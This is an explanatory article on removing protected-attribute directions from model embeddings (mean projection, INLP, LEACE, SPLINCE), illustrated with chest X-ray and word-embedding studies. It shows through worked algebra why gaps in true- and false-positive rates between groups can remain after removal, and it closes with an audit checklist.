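# Why group performance gaps remain after protected-attribute directions are removed from a representation, and how to audit them

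## Representations, attribute directions and performance gaps

Direction removal is a way to make a machine-learning model depend less on a characteristic such as sex, race or age. Many models first turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers and base every later step on that list. If the lists for men and for women differ on average, an engineer can calculate the direction in which they differ and remove it from every list. This takes little work because the original model stays unchanged. The better versions come with a mathematical guarantee about the group averages of the lists, but not about the finished system's error rates for men and women. Those error rates often still differ after the removal.

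### A chest X-ray model in two parts

Much of the recent evidence comes from chest X-ray models, which make a convenient example. A large image model converts a radiograph into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the representation or embedding. No single number has a meaning that a radiologist could look up. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, studied a network with 1,024 numbers in the layer before its output. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took lists of 512 or 768 numbers from three published models.

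The engineer then freezes the image model, so that its internal settings no longer change, and trains a small classifier, called the head, to predict a disease from the embeddings. The simplest head multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The outcome, written Y (W in some papers), is the disease. In this example it is pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The protected attribute, written Z, is a characteristic that should not put anyone at a disadvantage, such as race. A probe is another small classifier on the same embeddings, trained to predict Z instead of Y. Auditors use it to find out what the embeddings contain, not to diagnose patients.

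Glocker and colleagues measured their model's performance by race on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of radiographs from a Boston hospital. Their results for pleural effusion put a number on most of the basic measures:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 27% | 17% |
| True-positive rate | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| False-positive rate | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, counted here in radiographs. A threshold converts the model's scores into yes-or-no calls. Glocker and colleagues used a single threshold for all patients, aiming to flag 20% of the radiographs without an effusion. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of radiographs with an effusion that the model flags at that threshold, which was 84% for White patients and 79% for Black patients. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of radiographs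 without an effusion that it flags.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random radiograph with an effusion scores above a random one without; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The model's AUROC is slightly higher for Black patients, although it misses more of their effusions. This can happen because Black patients' scores are lower overall, so a common threshold falls at a different point in their score distribution. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports the same pattern across 117 models. None had a significant race difference in AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, yet at a shared threshold the highest and lowest FPR among race groups differed by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding. Reports of a performance gap therefore need to state which measure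 they use.

Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies. Of 100 radiographs with a score of 0.3, about 30 should show an effusion. A head can be calibrated overall but not within each group, for instance if an effusion is present in 32% of White patients' radiographs with that score and 22% of Black patients'.

### The attribute direction and its removal

An embedding of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 axes, but two axes are enough to show what removal does. Suppose the embeddings of female patients average (4, 3) and those of male patients average (0, 0). The arrow from one average to the other is the attribute direction. It has length 5, so the arrow of length 1 that points the same way is g = (0.8, 0.6). To find how far an embedding x lies along g, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products; the result is x·g. Removal takes away exactly that much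 of g:

x′ = x − (x·g) g

A radiograph at (5, 0) lies 4 units along the direction g = (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (1.8, −2.4). The female average moves from (4, 3) to (0, 0), where the male average already was. Every point ends up on a single line at right angles to g. In the full space, the same step removes only one of 768 dimensions.

After the removal, the groups have the same average representation, so any weighted sum of its numbers also has the same average in each group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that when the group means are equal, and only then, no linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This property is called linear guardedness, and papers often call the removal linear concept erasure.

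Groups with equal averages can still be distinguishable, though. Suppose that after removal half of the female patients sit at −1 on the remaining line, half at +1, and all the male patients at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way gives everyone the same score, but a rule that labels patients far from zero as female would classify everyone correctly.

The direction can also carry medical information. When a disease is more common in one group, the direction between the group averages points partly along the line that separates sick patients from healthy ones. In a two-dimensional example from He and colleagues, removing this direction makes some sick patients of one group overlap with healthy patients of the other. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attribute still varies systematically along the remaining dimension. This link between the attribute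 and the representation among people with the same outcome is called within-outcome dependence, and it can remain even when the groups' overall averages are equal.

### From word embeddings to people's records

The method became well known through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used an embedding trained on Google News that had 300 numbers per word. They took ten pairs such as she–he and woman–man, computed the difference within each pair, and used the main axis of those differences as the gender direction. They then removed that direction from the embedding of every word that is not gendered by definition ("nurse", but not "queen"). They also adjusted pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that both words were the same distance from each neutral word.

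For their main test, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a program to generate the 150 word pairs that best matched the analogy she–he, and ten crowd workers judged each pair. A majority found a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs before the removal and in 6% after it. Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. The researchers also described "indirect bias", which can appear between words that aren't gendered. For example, "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football". They saw improvement on that example, but had no ground truth for measuring the effect in general.

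Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined this indirect part. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original bias for 99.9% of the words before removal and 92.5% after. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.25% before removal and 88.88% after. After removal, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

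Part of the gender information that survived was still linear, because the clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary. Ten word pairs had given only a rough estimate of the direction that separates biased words. Readers often take the clustering result as proof that gender survived in nonlinear form, but the test can't show that. It did not compare linear and nonlinear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) makes that comparison on another embedding. After a more thorough linear removal, a linear classifier recovered gender with about 55% accuracy and a nonlinear one with about 94%.

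The two founding papers studied words, which have no error rates, so neither measured a performance gap between groups of people. Bower, Niss and colleagues (2018) measured one early on in *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes*. They used records of criminal defendants from the controversy over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. They estimated what race contributed to each entry, using regression among people with similar later records, and subtracted it. They then trained a model to predict reoffending and flagged everyone above the median score. The subtraction changed the false-negative rate (the share of actual reoffenders whom the model missed) from 50% for white and 23% for Black defendants to 31% and 35%, nearly closing the gap. The false-positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged) went from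 22% for white and 40% for Black defendants to 42% and 27%, so white defendants now had the higher rate.

### Encoding, linear use and subgroup gap

Much of the case for debiasing rests on the reasoning that a model encodes a protected attribute, the encoded attribute biases the model's predictions, and the biased predictions produce unequal performance. If so, removing the attribute should close the performance gap. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) spells out this reasoning and tests it by measuring three quantities separately on the same embeddings.

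Encoding is how well a probe can predict the attribute. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, fitted a linear probe to the chest X-ray model CheXzero and obtained an AUROC of 0.92 for sex, which is strong encoding. Linear use is how much the head's performance falls when an engineer removes the attribute's linear signal and retrains the head. If AUROC drops from 0.85 to 0.84, linear use is 0.01. The subgroup gap is the difference between groups in a stated measure of the head's performance, such as the 0.05 difference in TPR in the table above. The residual gap is the subgroup gap that remains after direction removal.

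A representation can encode an attribute that the head doesn't use. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes that a classifier has to sort by colour. Colour and shape depend on the same two numbers, but with different weights. A probe for shape will succeed completely, even though shape doesn't help to tell the colours apart. A successful probe is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a head uses an attribute. Kim and colleagues found a real case in which their probes predicted sex better than any other attribute, yet removing it barely reduced the head's performance.

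Probe results also need careful reading because an embedding can encode group membership while containing only medically relevant features, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If the embedding recorded only effusion, a probe would still predict race somewhat better than chance, because effusion rates differ between the groups (27% versus 17%).

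Even when a head uses the attribute, that use may not cause the performance gap. A head may perform worse for one group without using the attribute, because the disease looks different in that group or because the mix of cases differs. In Kim and colleagues' data, removing race barely changed the race gap in AUROC.

The chain does hold in some systems, however. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many chest X-ray models with different settings and found that those that encoded protected attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates, with correlations of up to 0.82. They add that encoding does not by itself imply unfairness. Some training choice could also have affected both the encoding and the gaps. Askari and Golnari provide better evidence because they intervened on the representation.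 Linearly removing sex, race and age together reduced the age-related gaps in how often their heads classified sick patients as healthy. An auditor cannot tell from a probe whether the chain holds in a particular system.

### Gaps in performance and gaps in prediction

Removal acts most directly on a quantity that is easy to mistake for a subgroup gap. The predicted gap is the difference between the head's average prediction for one group and its average prediction for the other. With the base rates above, an accurate head would give White patients an average probability of 0.27 and Black patients 0.17, a predicted gap of 0.10. Now remove the race direction and fit a head whose output is a plain weighted sum. Its average has to be the same for both groups, about 0.25 given the numbers of radiographs, and the predicted gap is zero. The patients are as ill as before. On average the head now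 understates the risk of White patients by 2 percentage points and overstates that of Black patients by 8. (A logistic head bends the sum into a probability, which makes the equality approximate.)

In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) found that models of how students learn predicted almost no gap once the group direction was removed, although all three sets of student records contained one. A tutoring program that used these predictions to offer help to students with low predicted success would then offer less help to the group that is behind. Removing the direction produces a predicted gap of zero by construction, so that result is not evidence that the system has become fairer.

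The same steps apply to carrying out a removal and evaluating one. The first is to remove the direction using data with known attribute labels, and the second is to check with probes on held-out data whether the linear signal is gone. The third is to measure TPR, FPR, AUROC and calibration for each group before and after removal, using the prediction head that will be deployed. If a gap remains, the next step is to diagnose its cause before attempting a repair, because a badly placed threshold and an embedding that lacks information about the disease in one group can produce the same shortfall in TPR. A new threshold may correct the first problem, but it cannot restore the information missing from the embedding.

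## Removing the direction and checking the removal

The common removal methods all aim to give the groups equal average representations. They differ in how they find the direction to delete and in what they do to the rest of the embedding. The choice of method can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the head that follows.

### Why equal averages stop a linear predictor

Let E be the representation of a randomly chosen person and let Z be 1 or 0 according to that person's group. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved the equivalence behind linear guardedness. Three statements are either all true or all false:

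- The groups have the same average representation.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with Z, or Cov(E, Z) = 0 for short.
- No linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. It is convex if the average penalty over several scores is always at least as large as the penalty for their average. Most probes are trained to minimise squared error or the logistic loss, and both are convex.

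The first two statements are equivalent. If p is the share of people with Z = 1, the covariance of the j-th number with Z equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the group averages of that number. Since p(1 − p) is not zero, the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

Now suppose the two groups have the same average representation, and any linear predictor of group membership gives each person the score b + w·x. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's score with their group's average score cannot raise the expected loss. A group's average score is b + w·(the group's average representation), which is the same for both groups. Everyone therefore gets the same score after the replacement, so some constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

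For the converse, suppose the averages differ in the j-th number. The best constant guess under the logistic loss gives everyone the probability p. If we add a weight t on the j-th number, the expected loss changes at the rate −Cov(E_j, Z) per unit of t at t = 0. This rate is not zero because the averages differ, so a small weight with the right sign gives a lower loss than the constant guess.

The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the earlier example, the female patients are split evenly between −1 and +1, and the male patients are at 0. If the groups are equally large, labelling everyone above 0.5 as female and everyone else as male is correct for three quarters of the patients, compared with half for a constant guess.

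An engineer can also use the theorem to judge a removal. If δ is the difference between the group averages, a linear map P turns it into Pδ, so the averages become equal exactly when Pδ = 0. This means that δ must be in the kernel of P, the set of vectors that P sends to zero. Infinitely many linear maps meet this condition, and any of them will do.

### Projecting out the mean difference

The simplest choice is the projection from the previous section, with δ as the attribute direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls this mean projection. Computing the averages takes one pass through the data, and the projection removes at most n − 1 dimensions for n groups.

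Four patients with embeddings of two numbers (u, v) are enough to compare the methods. The female patients are at (3, 1) and (−1, −1), and the male patients are at (1, 1) and (−3, −1). The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is δ = (2, 0). Mean projection sets u to zero for everyone, which leaves one female and one male patient at (0, 1) and one of each at (0, −1). No predictor, linear or nonlinear, can now tell the groups apart, although in larger data sets groups with equal averages rarely match exactly.

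An engineer can also equalise the group averages by subtracting each group's average from its members' representations. But this requires knowing every future patient's attribute, which a hospital may not have or may not be allowed to use. A study by He and colleagues found that a regression version of this subtraction made the attribute easier for nonlinear probes to recover among patients with the same diagnosis.

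Mean projection is vulnerable to a few extreme embeddings, which can pull a group's average away from most of its members. The group averages will still match after the removal, but a linear cut-off may separate most of one group from most of the other. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a multidimensional median as a safeguard and prove that it is close to the best possible in the worst case. However, it requires a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

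### Iterative nullspace projection

Before mean projection and LEACE, the usual method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It learns the directions from probes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute.
2. Project every embedding onto the probe's nullspace, which contains all directions at right angles to the probe's weights. The probe now gives everyone the same score.
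3. Train a new probe on the projected embeddings and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the largest group.

The repetition is necessary because a new probe can still predict the group after the first one is disabled. Ravfogel and colleagues used a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on word embeddings. In the four-patient example, this classifier separates the groups perfectly with the score u − 2v, which is +1 for both female patients and −1 for both male patients. Projecting out the score's direction moves the female patients to (2.8, 1.4) and (−1.2, −0.6) and the male patients to (1.2, 0.6) and (−2.8, −1.4). The group averages still differ, at (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, −0.4), and a new cut-off classifies three of the four patients correctly. Another round would guard the attribute, but it would move every patient to (0, 0) and delete whatever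 the embeddings contained about disease.

On real data, each round loses less, but the losses accumulate. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They inferred that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender. But by the equal-means theorem, deleting the single direction δ removes all linear signal from the fitting data when there are two groups. This suggests that INLP takes many rounds because it deletes probe directions instead of δ. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments and needed one mean projection where INLP took 10 to 15 rounds.

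INLP scored higher on a benchmark that compares word similarities with human judgements, with a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvement by adding random projections after the mean projection, so the benefit was unrelated to gender.

There is little reason to choose INLP for a new system, but an auditor needs to know it because many published experiments used it. A drop in task performance after INLP may come from the number of dimensions deleted rather than from the loss of the attribute. In an extreme case, Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 word classes (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT. Their own method removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still beat the majority guess.

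### LEACE and the role of whitening

Ravfogel and colleagues defended the right-angled projection as the least harmful, since it moves each point to the nearest place in the nullspace. Belrose and colleagues showed that this argument fixes too much in advance. The theorem restricts what a map deletes, but not where the remaining points have to lie. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), uses this freedom to make the average squared change to the embeddings as small as possible:

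r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean embedding. W is the whitening map, which rescales and rotates the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened attribute direction, or directions if there are more than two groups. W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula centres and whitens an embedding, finds its component along the attribute direction, converts that component back to the original scale and subtracts it from the embedding.

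For two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a linear score for group membership that accounts for correlations between the numbers. LEACE moves each embedding along δ in proportion to that score.

In the example, μ is (0, 0), the variances of u and v are 5 and 1, and their covariance is 2. With these values, the formula subtracts u − 2v from the first coordinate, so (u, v) becomes (2v, v). Both female patients move 1 to the left and both male patients move 1 to the right. The average squared change is 1, compared with 5 for mean projection.

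The difference comes from the correlation between u and v. Mean projection discards u, while LEACE replaces u with its best linear prediction from v, which is 2v. In general, LEACE uses the part of the embedding that mean projection leaves to reconstruct as much of the original as a linear formula can.

The drawback is having to estimate Σ, which has about 295,000 distinct entries for embeddings of 768 numbers. With a few hundred patients, that estimate is poor and mean projection is safer. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. He et al. estimate that fitting a close variant to n embeddings of d numbers takes about nd² + d³ operations. For 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers, this is about 60 billion operations, which take a modern computer seconds. An engineer can also accumulate the required averages and covariances batch by batch without storing all the embeddings.

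### SPLINCE, and when the choice of method matters

Any removal can weaken the link between the representation and the outcome Y. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method designed to prevent this. It finds a map that sets Cov(E, Z) to zero and leaves Cov(E, Y) unchanged. Fitting the map requires outcome labels as well as attribute labels. No such map exists when the two covariances point in the same direction, because it would have to both remove and preserve that direction.

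If only the female patient at (3, 1) has the disease, the covariance with the outcome points along (3, 1), and SPLINCE maps (u, v) to (3v, v).

| Patient | Original | Mean projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, ill | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Female, healthy | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−3, −1) |
| Male, healthy | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Male, healthy | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−3, −1) |
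| Average squared change | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

All three results depend on v alone, although they look different. From any of them, a linear head can produce any slope times v plus a constant. If an engineer retrains the head without restrictions, it will therefore have the same slope and make the same predictions whichever removal method was used.

This holds in any number of dimensions. Let P and Q be two projections with the same kernel. The part of x that P removes, x − Px, lies in that kernel, so Q also sends it to zero, and Qx = Q(Px). Any linear function of Qx is therefore also a linear function of Px, and swapping P and Q gives the reverse. Linear heads on Px and Qx can compute the same set of scores, so their best predictions are the same. Holstege and colleagues prove this for heads trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

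SPLINCE therefore cannot improve an unregularised linear head that the engineer retrains after the removal. He et al. compared SPLINCE with LEACE on chest radiographs from a New Zealand hospital. The AUROCs of the retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009, even though training used a mild regularisation penalty.

The choice of projection matters when the head is strongly penalised. With the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, a given slope on v in the example incurs ten times the penalty after mean projection that it does after SPLINCE, and twice the penalty after LEACE that it does after SPLINCE. A heavily penalised head will therefore learn a flatter slope after mean projection.

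The choice of removal method matters most when the head stays frozen. Before the removal, a head that reads off u gives the four patients scores of 3, −1, 1 and −3. Afterwards, it gives them all 0 with mean projection, but 2, −2, 2 and −2 with LEACE and 3, −3, 3 and −3 with SPLINCE.

Belrose and colleagues measured this effect in language models, where each layer takes the previous layer's output as input and is not retrained after the removal. They removed word-class information at the input of each layer, once with LEACE and once with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method that does not adjust for correlations. The prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions instead left it at 0.69. Part of the increase comes from losing the word-class information itself, which a language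 model needs for prediction, but the extra 1.5 bits per byte with SAL come from damage to other information.

### How a check can mislead

The obvious way to test a removal is to train a linear probe on the cleaned embeddings and check whether its AUROC is 0.5. A correct removal always passes this test on the data that the engineer used to fit the map. By the theorem, the best linear probe gives everyone the same score, and a constant score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, He and colleagues obtained that value in every run, with 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models. The test is still useful for finding bugs, because any other value means there is an error in the code or the probe's training.

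On photographs of new people, He and colleagues' linear probes reached average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554. The reason is estimation error. The engineer deletes the difference between the averages of a sample, which points in a slightly different direction from the difference in the population. The part of the true difference at right angles to the deleted direction survives. He and colleagues estimate its squared length, in whitened coordinates, as roughly

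(d − 1) / (n p (1 − p))

where d is the number of dimensions, n the size of the fitting sample and p the share of one group. If the original signal is strong, its strength drops out of the formula. They also convert this length into an AUROC that serves as a rough upper limit, since a real probe has to estimate the leftover direction from its own data.

For 768 dimensions and two equally large groups, the limit is about 0.71 with 5,000 fitting records and 0.57 with 50,000. If one group makes up 5% of the 5,000 records, the limit rises to about 0.90. The size of the smaller group therefore matters more than the total, and a removal can fail on new patients because there was too little data to fit it, even if the code is correct.

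When the embeddings are a fixed batch with known attribute labels, the engineer can fit the removal map on that batch. He et al. tried this with chest tubes as the attribute. A linear probe's AUROC for the tube fell from 0.608 to 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung, and from 0.604 to 0.530 among patients with a collapsed lung. The remaining signal is dependence between the embeddings and the tube within each outcome group, which a removal across all patients does not target.

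Removal can also be incomplete when the method is fitted and tested on different units of data. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on single radiographs but probed each patient's average embedding. On the radiology model RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell only from 0.998 to 0.683. They suggest the mismatch as one possible reason. Estimation error is a less likely reason because they fitted LEACE on all the patients they later probed.

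For example, one female patient has three radiographs with a value of 2, another has a single radiograph with a value of −2, and all the male patients' radiographs have a value of 1. Both groups average 1 when each radiograph counts equally, but the female average drops to 0 when each patient counts equally, while the male average stays at 1. Patients with many radiographs are often the sickest, so hospital data can easily contain such differences.

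Askari and Golnari also report a linear AUROC of 0.442 for age on another model, BiomedCLIP. Fitting the map on the probe's test data may have pushed this value below 0.5. If the group averages are equal over a whole data set, any small difference in the training part must be offset by an opposite difference in the test part, so a probe will rank the test patients backwards. A value below 0.5 therefore does not mean that the removal worked especially well.

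Later processing steps can also bring the difference back if they are nonlinear, whereas linear steps keep equal averages equal. In the example with female patients at −1 and +1, setting negative numbers to zero, as many neural networks do, raises the female average to 0.5 and leaves the male average at 0. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 can have a similar effect. When removing a direction inside a network, Belrose and colleagues therefore work forward from the first layer, fitting and applying each layer's map before fitting the next one on the altered output.

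### Editing coordinates instead of directions

Some methods edit the individual numbers that best predict the attribute instead of looking for a direction. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method, SFID, on photographs of faces, each of which the vision-language model CLIP had turned into 512 numbers. SFID selects the 100 numbers that are most useful for predicting an attribute such as gender and replaces each with a neutral value.

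A linear probe's accuracy for gender was 94.7% before this edit and 94.0% after it. Accuracy for race and age also fell by less than one percentage point when the edit targeted those attributes. The signal is spread too widely for such an edit to remove it. If the difference between two group averages were spread evenly over 512 numbers, neutralising 100 of them would leave 90% of its length.

The selected numbers were not specific to one attribute either. Of the 100 chosen for gender, 37 were also in the 100 chosen for race. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the gender selection on a second collection of photographs, only 40 of the 100 numbers were the same, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

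Removing directions worked far better than editing coordinates. Zhao and colleagues used INLP, which lowered the accuracy of predicting gender to 92.9% after removing one direction, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten. This does not show that gender occupies ten dimensions, because INLP's first probe direction need not be the mean difference, as in the four-patient example. With two groups, removing the mean difference alone would have been enough on the fitting data.

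Removing more directions than necessary can also damage information about other attributes. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race, the probe's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 68.3% for gender and from 60.2% to 47.5% for age. Removing ten directions for gender left accuracy for race and age almost unchanged, so the damage depends on which attribute is removed and has to be measured each time.

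### Checklist

1. Split the data by person before fitting anything, so that no one appears in both the fitting data and the test data.
2. Fit the map on the same unit that the head will receive, whether single records or patient averages.
3. Count the people in the smallest group and use the formula above to estimate how much linear signal will survive on new data.
4. Use LEACE by default, and mean projection if there are too few records to estimate the covariances. Consider SPLINCE if the head is frozen or heavily regularised and outcome labels are available.
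5. Confirm on the fitting data that the group averages are equal. If they aren't, look for a bug.
6. Train a new linear probe on the cleaned embeddings and test it on people whom neither the map nor the probe has seen. Do not reuse the probe from before the removal.
7. Repeat the probe after any later nonlinear step, including rescaling to length 1.
8. Delete the same number of random directions as a control, and compare the head's loss of performance with the loss after the real removal.
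9. Report a pass as a result about linear predictors across the whole population. Nonlinear probes, and probes among people with the same outcome, are separate tests.

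## Why error rates still differ when group averages are equal

After a perfect removal, any linear head gives both groups the same average score. But the TPR is calculated only over people who have the outcome, and the FPR only over people who don't. A group's average score combines both sets of people, weighted by the group's base rate. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other are ill, and ill people score higher than healthy ones, the overall averages can match only if people with the same diagnosis score differently in the two groups.

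### The offset identity

He and colleagues express this as an identity for linear heads. Number the groups 0 and 1, and for group z let

- π_z be the base rate,
- m_z be the average score of the negatives, the members without the outcome,
- d_z be the head's separation in that group, meaning how far the average score of the positives lies above m_z.

A share π_z of the group averages m_z + d_z and the rest average m_z, so the whole group averages m_z + π_z d_z. After a perfect removal this number is the same for both groups. Setting m₀ + π₀d₀ equal to m₁ + π₁d₁ and rearranging gives

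m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁

The left side is the offset, which is how far healthy members of group 1 score above healthy members of group 0. The derivation assumes only that the group averages are equal, so the result holds for any distribution of scores and any removal method that equalises the averages, whether or not the engineer retrains the head. On new patients, it holds only as closely as the averages still match.

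If the head separates the diagnoses equally well in both groups, with d₀ = d₁ = d, the offset is −(π₁ − π₀)d. Among people with the same diagnosis, the group with the higher disease rate then scores lower on average.

### Different base rates

A perfect removal can create a gap even when embeddings have only two numbers. The first number, u, tracks the disease. In both groups, it is normally distributed with variance 1 and averages 0 among healthy people and 2 among ill people. The second number, v, is the group, 0 or 1. In group 0, 20% of people are ill, compared with 60% in group 1.

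A head that uses only u has the same error rates in each group. With a threshold of 1, it catches 84% of the ill people and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy people in each group.

An engineer now removes the attribute direction. The group averages are (0.4, 0) and (1.2, 1), so the direction between them is (0.8, 1). A linear score does not change along this direction only if it is a multiple of u − 0.8v, plus a constant. A linear head that still detects the disease therefore has to subtract 0.8 for everyone in group 1. The identity gives the same offset, 0.2 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8.

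| After removal | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 60% |
| Average score, healthy | 0 | −0.8 |
| Average score, ill | 2 | 1.2 |
| Average score, everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TPR at threshold 1 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| FPR at threshold 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| AUROC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Within each group, the head still ranks ill people above healthy people as well as it did before. Only the groups' positions relative to each other have changed, so a common threshold now misses 42% of the ill people in group 1. A separate threshold of 0.2 for group 1 would restore both of that group's original error rates.

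An audit that compared only the AUROCs within each group would find no gap. The AUROC for the whole population does fall, from 0.92 to 0.87 if the groups are equally large. In half of the pairs it compares, the ill person belongs to group 1 and the healthy person to group 0, and the AUROC for those pairs is only 0.80. It rises to 0.98 for the opposite pairs, but they make up just 8% of the total.

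In practice, a head trained for accuracy on the original embeddings would use v. At any given u, a member of group 1 is more likely to be ill, so the most accurate head adds about 0.9 to that group's scores. At any common threshold, group 1 then has the higher TPR before the removal and the lower TPR after it.

The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for the effusion model of Glocker and colleagues, if its scores follow bell curves of equal spread. The model's FPRs of 22% for White patients and 15% for Black patients imply that healthy Black patients scored about 0.26 standard deviations below healthy White patients. The AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.91 imply separations between patients with and without effusion of about 1.73 standard deviations for White patients and 1.90 for Black patients. If an engineer removed the race direction and these separations stayed the same, healthy Black patients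 would have to score 0.27 × 1.73 − 0.17 × 1.90, or about 0.14, standard deviations above healthy White patients.

At a threshold that keeps the FPR for White patients at 22%, the FPR for Black patients would rise from 15% to about 27%. Their TPR would rise from 0.79 to about 0.90, going from five points below the TPR for White patients (0.84) to about six points above it. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they show that even a ten-point difference in base rates can affect error rates.

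### Different separation

A gap can also remain when base rates are the same. Suppose half of each group is ill, but the disease is harder to see in group 1, so d₀ = 2 and d₁ = 1. The identity then gives an offset of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5.

| After removal | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, healthy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score, ill | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average score, everyone | 1 | 1 |
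| TPR at threshold 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| FPR at threshold 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| AUROC within the group | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The head is worse for group 1 on every measure, although the average scores are equal and it flags exactly half of each group. A separate threshold for group 1 doesn't solve the problem this time, because lowering it to 0.5 raises the group's TPR to 0.84 but also raises its FPR to 0.50.

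Equalising the averages can shift one group's scores relative to the other's, which changes any gap that depends on a common threshold. But it cannot move the ill and healthy members of group 1 further apart if the embedding lacks the information that distinguishes them.

The identity also shows when both gaps vanish. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread and a single threshold, the FPRs match if the offset is zero, which requires π₀d₀ = π₁d₁. The TPRs match if the two groups' positives have the same average score, which requires (1 − π₀)d₀ = (1 − π₁)d₁. Adding the two equations gives d₀ = d₁, so the base rates must also be equal unless the head does not separate positives from negatives (d₀ = d₁ = 0).

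When base rates differ, TPRs can match without FPRs matching, but only by coincidence. With base rates of 20% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, the head would need to separate positives from negatives exactly twice as well in group 1 as in group 0. If a removal closes the TPR gap, the auditor should therefore check the FPRs before calling the removal a success.

### Two kinds of guardedness

The removals described so far equalise the group averages over the whole population, which He and colleagues call global guardedness. An engineer might also want within-outcome guardedness, where the two groups have equal averages among ill people and equal averages among healthy people. This would eliminate the offset.

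Within-outcome guardedness means that m₁ = m₀ and d₁ = d₀ = d for every linear score. If global guardedness also holds, the identity reduces to 0 = (π₀ − π₁)d. When the base rates differ, d must therefore be zero, so no linear score separates ill people from healthy people on average. With different base rates, a representation can thus have at most two of global guardedness, within-outcome guardedness and a linear signal for the disease.

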